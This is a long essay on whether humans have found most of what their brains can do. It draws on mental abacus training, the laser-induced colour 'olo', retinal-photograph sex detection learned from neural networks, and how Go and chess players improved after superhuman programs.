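An abacus is a frame of beads on rods, where each rod represents one digit of a number. On the Japanese version, a bead above a crossbar counts as five and each of four beads below it counts as one. To show 7, the user moves the upper bead and two lower ones to the crossbar. She adds by moving more beads and carrying to the next rod when one is full. After long practice, many users can calculate without the frame by imagining the beads moving.

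Mental abacus calculation is a way to do exact arithmetic with pictures instead of words. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* describes how the psychologist Giyoo Hatano and colleagues tested it by asking experts questions while they added. The experts could answer simple non-mathematical questions without slowing down or making more mistakes, but they found mathematical questions very difficult. In three national champions, visual and spatial tasks disrupted memory for digits more than verbal tasks did. The champions could remember far longer strings of digits than other people, but their memory for letters and the names of fruit was ordinary.

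Abacus users can picture the beads exactly, even though people can normally hold only three or four objects in visual memory at once and a five-digit number can need more than a dozen beads. After a study of 38 people, which *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains* summarises, Michael Frank and David Barner proposed that users divide the picture into columns and store each column as one object with its own internal detail. On this account, training packs more into each object without increasing the number that visual memory can hold, much as Faloon packed four digits into a running time. Many users also move their fingers as they calculate, and *A Feel for Numbers* argues that these movements support the imagined picture.

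At the Memoriad 2024 contest, Jeonghee Lee of South Korea mentally solved ten addition problems, each a sum of ten 10-digit numbers, in a total of 122 seconds, according to World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024). That is about eight digits a second. Anyone who learned addition at school could get the same answers on paper, but it would take most of an hour.

Nobody could learn to picture an abacus until somebody had built one, even though, as with reading, human brains were capable of learning the skill long before then. This matters when judging how thoroughly people have searched for new abilities.

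### Skills that look like magic

Trevor Rainbolt plays GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a street-level photograph and guess where it was taken. The essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* describes a video in which he identifies Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky, Jordan from some pavement, and other countries after a tenth of a second. The essay uses such cases to argue that if people can do things this surprising, a superintelligence could do far more.

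Readers of the essay objected that the video shows only his best moments. One added that Rainbolt credits the skill largely to deliberate practice and that dozens of players are better. These two points make the feat less mysterious but better evidence of what training can do, because it doesn't depend on one exceptional person. The same reader said that AI systems trained on the game had been dramatically better than Rainbolt for years. A human skill can therefore look almost impossible to other people and still be far from the best possible.

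Blindfold chess, in which a player keeps every position in mind without seeing the boards, has a much longer history. The record rose from two games at once in 1265 to 45 in 1947, when Miguel Najdorf won 39 of them. It then stood until 2011, when Marc Lang played 46. Few players attempt such a display, and the memory records show how quickly results can improve once many people compete. This weakens the argument, which a supporter of the exploration argument could make, that those 64 years suggest people had nearly reached the brain's limit.

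Expert memory of this kind depends on familiar patterns. Chase and Ericsson cite experiments in which chess masters looked at a position for five to ten seconds and recalled it almost perfectly, while beginners could place only three or four pieces. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, everyone did badly.

### Does training carry over?

If practice strengthened some general power of the brain, people who trained one skill should get better at others. Psychologists have tested this mostly with *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies, which measured the difference between trained and comparison groups in standard deviations:

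- On tasks much like those in the training, the difference was about 0.8, which puts the average trained person ahead of roughly 79 per cent of the comparison group.
- On other tests of working memory it was about 0.3, ahead of roughly 62 per cent.
- On tests of reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic it was under 0.1, which is close to no effect.

More recent work has found the same. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (2024) combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials and found a small but reliable gain in working memory. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) reviews a similar analysis by Sala and colleagues and concludes that training does not improve abilities less closely related to it. Some meta-analyses have reported wider benefits. However, *Can we enhance working memory?* describes criticism that they included studies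 whose comparison group did nothing, so the trained group might have improved simply because it expected to.

The training in these trials was often short, sometimes only 10 or 12 hours, and hundreds of hours might do more. Faloon's unchanged letter span and the ordinary letter spans of the abacus champions suggest otherwise, but that evidence comes from only a handful of people.

### Degree or kind?

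All these feats differ from ordinary performance only in degree under the strict definition. Anyone with paper can write down 4,620 digits or add ten long numbers, and someone with enough time and a library of photographs could probably match a stretch of road to the right country.

The third premise of the exploration argument is about what a brain can do without paper, so the verdict is less obvious. Modern memory records would have amazed a Roman teacher of rhetoric, but he would have recognised the technique. The mental abacus is a better candidate for something new, because it lets people do exact arithmetic with mental images, and someone who had never seen an abacus is unlikely to have thought of that. Even so, people could already add in their heads, and the new method mainly makes them faster and more accurate.

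Supporters of the exploration argument can fairly say that decades of intense competition have improved old abilities, with no sign of a larger short-term memory or a sharper mind in general. Their opponents can reply that the method of loci was more than two thousand years old when memory competitions began, and that the record for digits memorized in an hour then rose fivefold in 26 years. For memory, these records refute the claim that brains have shown most of what they can do if the claim is about *how much* they can do, but modestly support it if it is about *what kinds* of thing they can do.

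## New perceptions: an unseen colour, designed stimuli and retinal photographs

Faloon and the memory champions practised with digits, cards and other familiar things. But the exploration argument also assumes that the conditions people have tried are similar to those that would bring out any abilities the brain has not yet shown. A fair test of that assumption has to give a brain input it could not have received before.

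### A colour outside the natural range

The human eye detects colour with three types of cone cell, which respond best to short (S), medium (M) and long (L) wavelengths of light. The brain judges a colour largely by comparing how strongly each type responds. The M cones' range lies between the other two, which together cover all of it, so any light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both.

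Mixing lights cannot get around this. If L, M and S stand for the strength of the three responses, the M cones' share of the total is

*m* = M / (L + M + S).

The share for a mixture is a weighted average of the shares for its ingredients, so it can't exceed the share for the best single wavelength, which is below 1. So no lamp, paint or sunset can excite the M cones alone.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, avoided the problem by aiming light at individual cells:

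1. They mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in a small patch of a person's retina and identified the type of each one.
2. While the person stared at a fixed point, they tracked the retina with nearly invisible infrared light, because an eye keeps moving slightly even when its owner tries to hold it still.
3. A computer worked out where each cone was at that moment, and a laser delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses a second to the chosen cones.

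When the laser targets only M cones, the person sees a colour the team named "olo". It fills a square 0.9 degrees wide, nearly twice the width of the full moon, a little to one side of where the person is looking.

Nobody has yet seen pure olo, because some of the light reaches cones that were not targeted. Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that cones captured stayed in the targeted cells, while the rest leaked into their neighbours. In one participant, 32 per cent of the cones were M cones. If the leaked light spread evenly, M cones received 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.32, or about 55 per cent of the captured light, compared with 32 per cent if all of it had spread evenly.

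Even so, the team showed that the colour lay outside the natural range. Participants saw olo and an adjustable colour alternating in the same square, for a second each, and turned dials until the two looked alike. The adjustable colour came from a laser tuned to almost a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce. Participants could also dilute either colour with white light. Every participant had to dilute olo to get a match, whereas an ordinary teal would have required them to dilute the laser light. Once diluted, olo matched light of between 501 and 512 nanometres. Participants rated olo's saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the single-wavelength colours.

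As a control, the team sometimes moved each pulse two cones away from its target. Participants then saw the laser's normal colour instead of the unusual ones. They also could no longer tell which way a red line was pointing on an olo background, which they did reliably when the pulses were on target.

Only five people took part, making 222 matches for olo and other colours. Three were coauthors who knew the purpose of the study, though not which condition they were seeing. Enthusiasm could have influenced their descriptions, but the result doesn't depend on those alone. Participants also had to add white to olo to match it, which is harder to explain by enthusiasm.

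Two vision scientists question whether olo is a *new* colour. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), John Mollon calls it a teal more saturated than any we typically meet, and says that it is not a new hue and that somebody had probably seen it before. In Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Say They've Discovered a New Color*, John Barbur similarly describes it as "a more saturated green". The participants' own names for it included "teal" and "green, a little blue". Fong and colleagues also mention an older method, in which a person looks at bright red light to make the L cones less sensitive and then looks at green. The effect fades quickly and is hard to measure, but somebody may well have glimpsed something like olo that way.

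The critics seem right about what matters here. Olo is a new point in the space of colours, but the participants recognised it as an extreme version of a familiar colour, and seeing it did not let them do anything new. They could tell which way the line pointed because the laser had drawn it in colours they could distinguish, just as most people can with a red line on a green card.

### One more shade or one more dimension

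Normal colour vision has three dimensions because there are three types of cone. Olo lies further out in that space than ordinary colours, but a fourth type of signal could add a new dimension. A person who learned to use that signal would gain an ability as well as an experience, because they could distinguish lights that look identical to everyone else.

Fong and colleagues suggest using their system to look for this. By adjusting the pulses, they could make some cones respond as if they contained a different pigment, and test whether a colour-blind person gained full colour vision or a person with normal vision gained a fourth dimension of colour. As a precedent, they cite an experiment in which gene therapy gave adult squirrel monkeys a third type of cone, and the monkeys began to behave like animals with three-colour vision. Fong told Live Science (*Scientists hijacked the human eye*)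 that a colour-blind person might learn to see in this way, but nobody has yet done it.

The participants' brains don't count as unaugmented by the strict definition, because they needed a room full of optical equipment and eye drops to widen their pupils. Olo therefore can't refute the third premise of the exploration argument. But the laser changes only what reaches the retina, not the brain itself, so the experiment still reveals something about what an ordinary brain can do with an unusual input. The main difference from the mental abacus is that abacus users keep their skill without the frame, whereas nobody can see olo after leaving the laboratory.

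Olo shows that human history was an incomplete search. The roughly 10²⁰ seconds of human experience so far contain almost no cases of M cones responding alone, and another 10²⁰ seconds of looking at natural scenes would have added hardly any. Yet when the participants' brains received this signal, they saw a very strong teal. This slightly favours the exploration argument, because a new input did not bring out a new ability. The evidence is weak, however, since the participants had no reason to learn anything from the signal and little time to do so.

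### Sentences that excite the language network

Researchers can also use a model of the brain's responses to search for unusual stimuli. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, did this for the language network, a group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes that respond to speech, writing and sign language.

Five people first read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The team then fed the same sentences to GPT2-XL, a language model, which turned each one into a list of numbers, **x**. They looked for a list of weights, **w**, such that the sum **w·x** came close to the network's measured response, *y*. The method, called ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

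Σ (*y*ᵢ − **w·x**ᵢ)² + λ‖**w**‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. On sentences that the team had held back, the correlation between predictions and responses was 0.38. Even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.56, because the measurements were noisy.

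The model could now predict the response to any sentence without a scan. Tuckute and colleagues applied it to about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text. Reading them all in the scanner at the original experiment's rate would have taken each person about 3,600 sessions. They kept the 250 sentences with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch".

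Three new people then read both sets, mixed in with the original 1,000 sentences. The response to the "drive" sentences was 85.7 per cent higher than to the originals, and the response to the "suppress" sentences was 97.5 per cent lower. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of a single type, the responses were only 12.9 per cent higher and 56.6 per cent lower. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured.

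The model also gave only loose control over the response to any one sentence. Across all 1,500 sentences, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.43, so the model accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation (0.43²). For the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone, it accounted for about 9 per cent.

The difference depended mostly on how well formed and how surprising a sentence was. A word's surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is its probability given the words before it, so unlikely words have high surprisal. The drive sentences are strange but almost make sense, while most of the suppress sentences could come from any novel.

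The study measured brain activity and did not test whether anyone could do something they could not do before. A stronger brain response is not in itself a new ability. For example, an awkward sentence can make the language network more active without helping the reader understand more.

Most of the stimuli were not new either, because the model picked every drive sentence from an existing collection of text. In a smaller test with two participants, the team created new sentences by altering random ones step by step. The sentences meant to raise the response increased it by 57 per cent, but those meant to lower it failed, probably because many of the altered sentences resembled lists of words, which the model had never learned to handle.

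The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) still cites the result and describes language models as the best available models of the human language network. Some of the later work it covers does the reverse, using brain scans to improve language models. In one study, researchers adjusted ten language models along directions that the models' internal activity shared with scans of people doing various tasks, and the models' reasoning accuracy rose by up to 13 points.

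The method matters more to the exploration argument than the sentences do. It lets researchers try millions of stimuli on a model and save the scanner for the best few hundred, a much faster search than any culture could carry out. However, Tuckute's team could only search for sentences that would raise or lower a response they had already measured. To search for a new ability this way, they would need examples of people showing it, and by definition there are none. The method would suit existing abilities better. For instance, it could find explanations that people learn from faster or, more worryingly, messages that persuade them.

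### A difference that eye doctors had not noticed

Machines can also reveal new skills by performing them first. Doctors have been able to look at the living retina since Hermann von Helmholtz introduced the ophthalmoscope in 1851, and they now photograph it routinely. But nobody had learned to tell a patient's sex from these photographs.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict the risk of heart disease and traits that affect it. The networks estimated a patient's age to within about 3.3 years on average and identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of patients.

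The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen photograph of a man's retina as more male than a randomly chosen photograph of a woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so Poplin's networks would have scored the man's photograph higher in about 97 of every 100 pairs.

Other teams soon found the same signal. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that clinicians built without writing any code. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, even though clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas. Its accuracy on single photographs dropped from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent when they came from a different clinic.

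In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list some of eye doctors' guesses about what the networks were using, from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. They trained their own network, which classified 82.9 per cent of single photographs correctly, and then covered parts of the pictures with grey squares to see when its answers changed. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, strongly affected the network's answer in 80 per cent of 120 photographs. Poplin's team had also found that their networks relied mainly on the optic disc and the blood vessels, which makes mascara an unlikely explanation.

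Dieck and colleagues noticed that certain blood vessels tended to leave the disc at different angles in men and women. They put a lesson about this online, followed by 50 practice photographs and a test on 50 more. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54 per cent, although the best reached about 70 per cent.

### Fifteen minutes of training

In 2023 a team in Vancouver had more success. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated a neural network as something to observe, much as a biologist observes an animal, and then tested their guesses about it:

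1. They trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's.
2. They made images showing which parts of a photograph influenced it, and others in which the network had altered a photograph to look more male or more female. From these they drew up 14 hypotheses.
3. They measured the relevant features in 100 new photographs, and nine of the hypotheses held up.
4. They tested those nine on 400 more photographs, and five held up again.

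On average, men's retinal blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions than women's, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. These average differences were small. Men averaged about 349 junctions and women about 333, while the numbers within each sex typically varied by more than 50. Two of the five differences only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

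The team then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a man's retina beside a woman's and had to pick the man's. After 100 trials, they had about 15 minutes of training: a short presentation on the new signs and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Then they did another 100 trials without feedback.

Because they were judging pairs, their scores can be set beside the AUCs of the networks:

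| Judge | Correct choices between a man's and a woman's retina |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 51.6% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 65.9% |
| Non-experts before training | 52.0% |
| Non-experts after training | 66.2% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, on two sets of photographs | 66% and 73% |
| Poplin and colleagues' networks | 97% |

The judges saw different photographs, so small differences in the table mean little. Before training, neither group did significantly better than chance. Afterwards, both were about as good as the network that inspired the training. That network was weak because it had learned from only about 3,300 photographs, while Poplin's had learned from roughly 540 times as many.

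These results look much better than those of Dieck's quiz partly because judging one photograph is harder than comparing two. If the evidence for the two sexes follows bell curves of equal width, a person who judges 66 per cent of pairs correctly would judge about 61 per cent of single photographs correctly, which is still well above 54 per cent.

A similar calculation suggests that people learned slightly more than the five signs. If the signs were independent, a judge who measured all of them exactly and combined them in the best way would be right about 65 per cent of the time. Longer vessels tend to have more branches, so the signs aren't independent and the true figure must be lower. Yet people scored 66 per cent by eye. They may have picked up other clues from the practice pairs, or the differences may have been clearer in the photographs they saw.

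Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with earlier research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, which people had thought took long experience to learn. Beginners quickly performed as well as professionals once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, so there too, finding out what to look for was harder than learning to see it.

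Identifying a patient's sex from a retinal photograph has little medical use, because doctors already know the patient's sex. The Vancouver team chose the task as a test case and has since moved on to studying disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to 2,967 photographs to study whether diabetes damages the eyes of men and women differently.

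### What the new skill does to the premise

Of these three cases, the retinal one is the strongest evidence against the idea that humans have already shown nearly everything their minds can do. The strict definition excludes the skill on a technicality, because it requires a photograph and therefore a camera. But the camera only supplies the image, and the trained person judges it unaided. Human brains had always been capable of this, and a quarter of an hour of training was enough to reveal it.

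There are probably a great many skills like it. Any trait that leaves a faint trace in a picture, a voice or a walk could be the basis of such a skill, and people have had reason to look for only a few of these traces. A machine can find one and people can then learn to detect it, as they have learned some chess ideas from machines.

Supporters of the exploration argument can answer that people have always sorted pictures into two groups, and that a new pair of groups does not make this a new kind of ability. That is fair, and it protects the claim that few new *kinds* of ability remain. But it makes the claim less interesting, because the claim would still hold if a person acquired thousands of useful skills that nobody had ever had.

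The gap between 66 and 97 per cent is harder to interpret. In Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the research, attributes people's remaining errors to differences that nobody has discovered yet. If so, better lessons should bring people closer to the machines. Dieck and colleagues suggest that some of the features may be "even unconceivable to us". The networks might, for example, add up thousands of faint, unnamed clues that nobody could keep in mind together.

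A person could in principle do a network's arithmetic on paper, although just reading aloud the 22 million adjustable numbers in Poplin's main network, at one per second, would take more than eight months. Following the procedure would not make the person any better at seeing the difference. A better test would be to repeat the Vancouver method with a network as accurate as Poplin's. If trained people kept improving as researchers found more signs, the machines' advantage would be one of degree. If they stopped at about 70 per cent however good the lessons were, the limit would more likely be in human vision or memory. That alone would not show that people could not understand the missing clues.

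## Chess and Go after machines overtook the best players

Go can show how much people miss even when they search hard. The retina case can't, because hardly anyone had a reason to tell men's retinas from women's before machines did it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) dates Chinese rulebooks for the modern game to as early as 557 and suggests thinking of Go as a problem that people have worked on together for almost two thousand years. The exploration argument should hold for Go if it holds anywhere, because the rules are simple, the board never grows, and the best players have long had titles and a living to compete for.

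Even a bounded space can be far too big to search, though. Counting rotated and mirrored boards as the same, the first seven moves in Go allow about 94 quadrillion sequences, and the first two allow about 16,400. In 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024, Beheim found 256 of these two-move openings, and eight of them made up 90 per cent of the games. Most of the openings missing from those games are probably poor, but players have mostly avoided them without testing them.

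Adding players did not always widen the search either. Openings were especially varied in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and least varied when there were the most players. Beheim suggests that large, well-connected groups settle on the same moves too quickly. Sometimes one expert's opinion was enough to narrow play. In 1996 Go Seigen, among the strongest players of the century, criticised an eighth move that had a respectable winning record, and it soon vanished from professional play. These findings are a problem for the exploration argument where it relies on large numbers of people.

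### Sixty-six flat years

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. A human could still play a move with those odds, but most positions in Go arise only once, so nobody gets 10,000 tries at the same one.

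To find out how human play changed after this, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and scored them with KataGo, a later program that also far outplays people:

1. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after it.
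2. It made the same estimate for the move that the professional had played.
3. The quality score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the best move gave a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 49 per cent, the score was 97.

The researchers measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database. They counted a game as more novel if that move came sooner.

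The quality of Go players' moves barely changed between 1950 and 2016. It then rose sharply, and players began to leave known sequences earlier. Allowing for differences between players and stages of the game, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. A novel move had typically been 0.61 points worse than a familiar one before AlphaGo, but was only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

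A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if gains accumulated simply, 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to an advantage of about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

The programs probably caused the improvement. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment in which Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. They also summarise work by Choi and colleagues, who found that after a free program came out in early 2017, the quality of play rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained the most.

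Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think players did more than memorise the machines' moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line also got better. Because the study used KataGo to rate the moves, people who train with such programs may score higher partly because they have picked up its style. But a program that beats every human is still a reasonable guide to good play.

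In 2015 professionals were not close to the limit of the human brain, though a supporter of the exploration argument could have cited decades of flat results as evidence that they were close to that limit, or even to the limit of the game. If each of those 66 years counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 68 chance of a breakthrough in the next year. When the breakthrough came, players' brains and incentives were much the same, but they could now learn from machines that played better than they did.

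### What the long search did find

Human players' own search for good openings looks better in Beheim's data. He measured how much the mix of first and second moves changed from year to year and found a spike in 2018, after which the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. The mix changed far more in the early 1930s, when Go Seigen and other young professionals tried many new openings. The main families of openings that people play today developed during the twentieth century, before any program was strong. This is compatible with the results of Shin and colleagues, because players can keep the same first two moves and still play the next 58 much better.

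Machines provide an independent check on these openings. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned only by playing against itself, and it mostly rediscovered human opening theory in Go. Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess, and came to prefer many of the same first moves as people do, in roughly the same proportions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its network, even though it never saw a human game.

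This supports a modest version of the exploration argument, in which a long search finds the broad outlines of a subject but misses much of the detail. But players took most of Go's history to find even the outlines. Beheim thinks AlphaGo's style would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and "totally alien" to those of feudal Japan.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players chose for themselves what to study. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried instead to extract particular ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to the best chess players in the world. Inside the network, a chess position becomes a long list of numbers, **z**. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to another list, **v**, and that the sum **v·z** is high when the concept is present. They worked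 in four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one a little stronger than the other, preferred different moves. An idea that separates two such strong players is likely to be subtle.
2. Before moving, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations. The researchers looked for the simplest **v** that distinguished the continuation it chose (+) from those it rejected (−). In symbols, they minimised ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the entries in **v**, on the condition that **v·z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v·z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*. For things that a plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.
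3. They checked that another network could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these and tested it on others. The need for a student that did not already know the concept ruled out 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

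The last step measures novelty only against a sample of human games, not against everything people know about chess. The difference between the two sets of games was also small. In one layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways, and positions from human games varied in 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

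| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move looks harmless, but it weakens the defences around Black's king so much that White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, four moves later and still be better off. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

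Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues say that combining them in such positions was new, and a grandmaster called part of another plan from the same concept "not natural". This makes the combination a new idea within chess rather than a new kind of thinking.

A study of four people can show that this kind of learning is possible, but not how common it is or how much of AlphaZero's strength people could gain from it. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to go either way, eight or more improvements would occur about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. However, that standard error looks too small,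 because the usual formula can't give less than about 0.3 for these results.

The study also had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles, so the players may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas. But an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the final test the grandmasters often wrote about AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which would have lowered their scores.

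The third step limits what the experiment can show about cognitive closure. The researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so they could not have found out whether AlphaZero also has concepts that no human could learn.

### Seven hundred rating points

Learning from machines has not brought people anywhere near them. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected score:

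expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives ratings from late 2023 of 3545 for Stockfish, the strongest chess program, and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human. That is a gap of 706 points, so Carlsen's expected score is about 1.7 per cent, the equivalent of three or four draws in a hundred games and no wins.

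Carlsen's rating has hardly changed since. *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026) shows him still first with 2840, ahead of Hikaru Nakamura with 2810. Nakamura's expected score against him is about 46 per cent. Bilalić and colleagues put the 2023 version of Stockfish at over 3550, so Carlsen's expected score against it is at most about 1.7 per cent. (They say a gap of this size gives the program a 99.9 per cent chance of winning, but the Elo formula gives it an expected score of 98.3 per cent.) Later versions are probably stronger.

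These figures are approximate because Elo ratings are relative. They are calculated from results within a group of players, and top players rarely play serious games against programs, so few results link the human and program scales. A program's strength also depends on its hardware and thinking time. The problem is worse in Go, where Beheim reports that no human has ever been rated above 3,900 and that AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. That rating could only come from games between machines, since people would lose almost every time. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero, but no one could realistically test this.

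The 700-point rating gap is only a rough minimum for the headroom in chess, because nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. But even a perfect player would beat Stockfish's score against Carlsen by less than two percentage points.

By the strict definition, this is still a difference in degree, because chess has a finite number of positions and a person with unlimited time and paper could work out the best move in each. The machines lead partly because they are faster, but AlphaZero's ideas show that they also judge positions better.

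### How wide is the human range?

The first working chess program appeared in 1958, and Herbert Simon, one of its creators, predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. Deep Blue did so almost forty years later, in 1997, by examining about 200 million moves a second. The best commercial programs reached the top human ratings later, between 2002 and 2006, according to Bilalić and colleagues.

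This history matters to a dispute about how much people differ in intelligence. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense, while the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny. If so, a machine that reached the average human level might pass Einstein a day later, and the best human performance would be an unremarkable point on a much longer scale.

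Katja Grace looked at how machines had progressed and found that they moved slowly through the range of human skill. Chess programs needed about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. In Go, the best program of 1997 needed a head start of 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old, and it took almost two more decades for a program to beat a champion.

An obvious argument for Yudkowsky's view is that all human brains are built alike. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, responds with an analogy to a yard full of rocket cars that share one design, though some barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing such a car takes an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car barely crawls may be two centuries away from building a rocket car. Human brains could likewise differ in performance because each carries a different load of harmful mutations.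 If so, the similarity of two brains would show very little about how hard it is to design something that performs like the better one.

Alexander found Grace's data convincing but puzzling and considered several explanations. One is that brains did not evolve for chess, so playing it is like building a calculator out of blocks inside a computer game, which would run slowly even on a very powerful computer. People would then vary in how much of their brain's power they can use for chess. But driving uses abilities that brains did evolve for, and when he wrote, self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers. He ended up suspecting that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences among humans are large.

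How quickly machines crossed the human range in chess depends partly on whether one counts the time people spent designing them or the time the machines spent learning. A reader of Understanding AI's essay pointed out that AlphaZero learned chess from scratch in nine hours. It crossed the whole human range in that time, as Yudkowsky's picture suggests, but researchers had first spent decades working out how to build it, as Grace's data show. Anyone who forecasts that machines will go quickly from average to brilliant at a new task therefore needs a reason to think that the slow design work is already done.

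Ratings suggest that human skill varies widely, at least in chess. The average rated player has about 1,500 points, so Carlsen is some 1,340 points above average and only about 710 below Stockfish. But much of that range comes from training, and a rating gap does not measure how much two brains differ.

Even if the human range is wide, there can still be a lot above it. In 2006 the best available program was rated 2872, equal to Carlsen's highest rating in the yearly lists that Bilalić and colleagues used. Programs have since gained almost 700 more points, although progress slowed for a few years after they passed the best humans.

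### What is special about games

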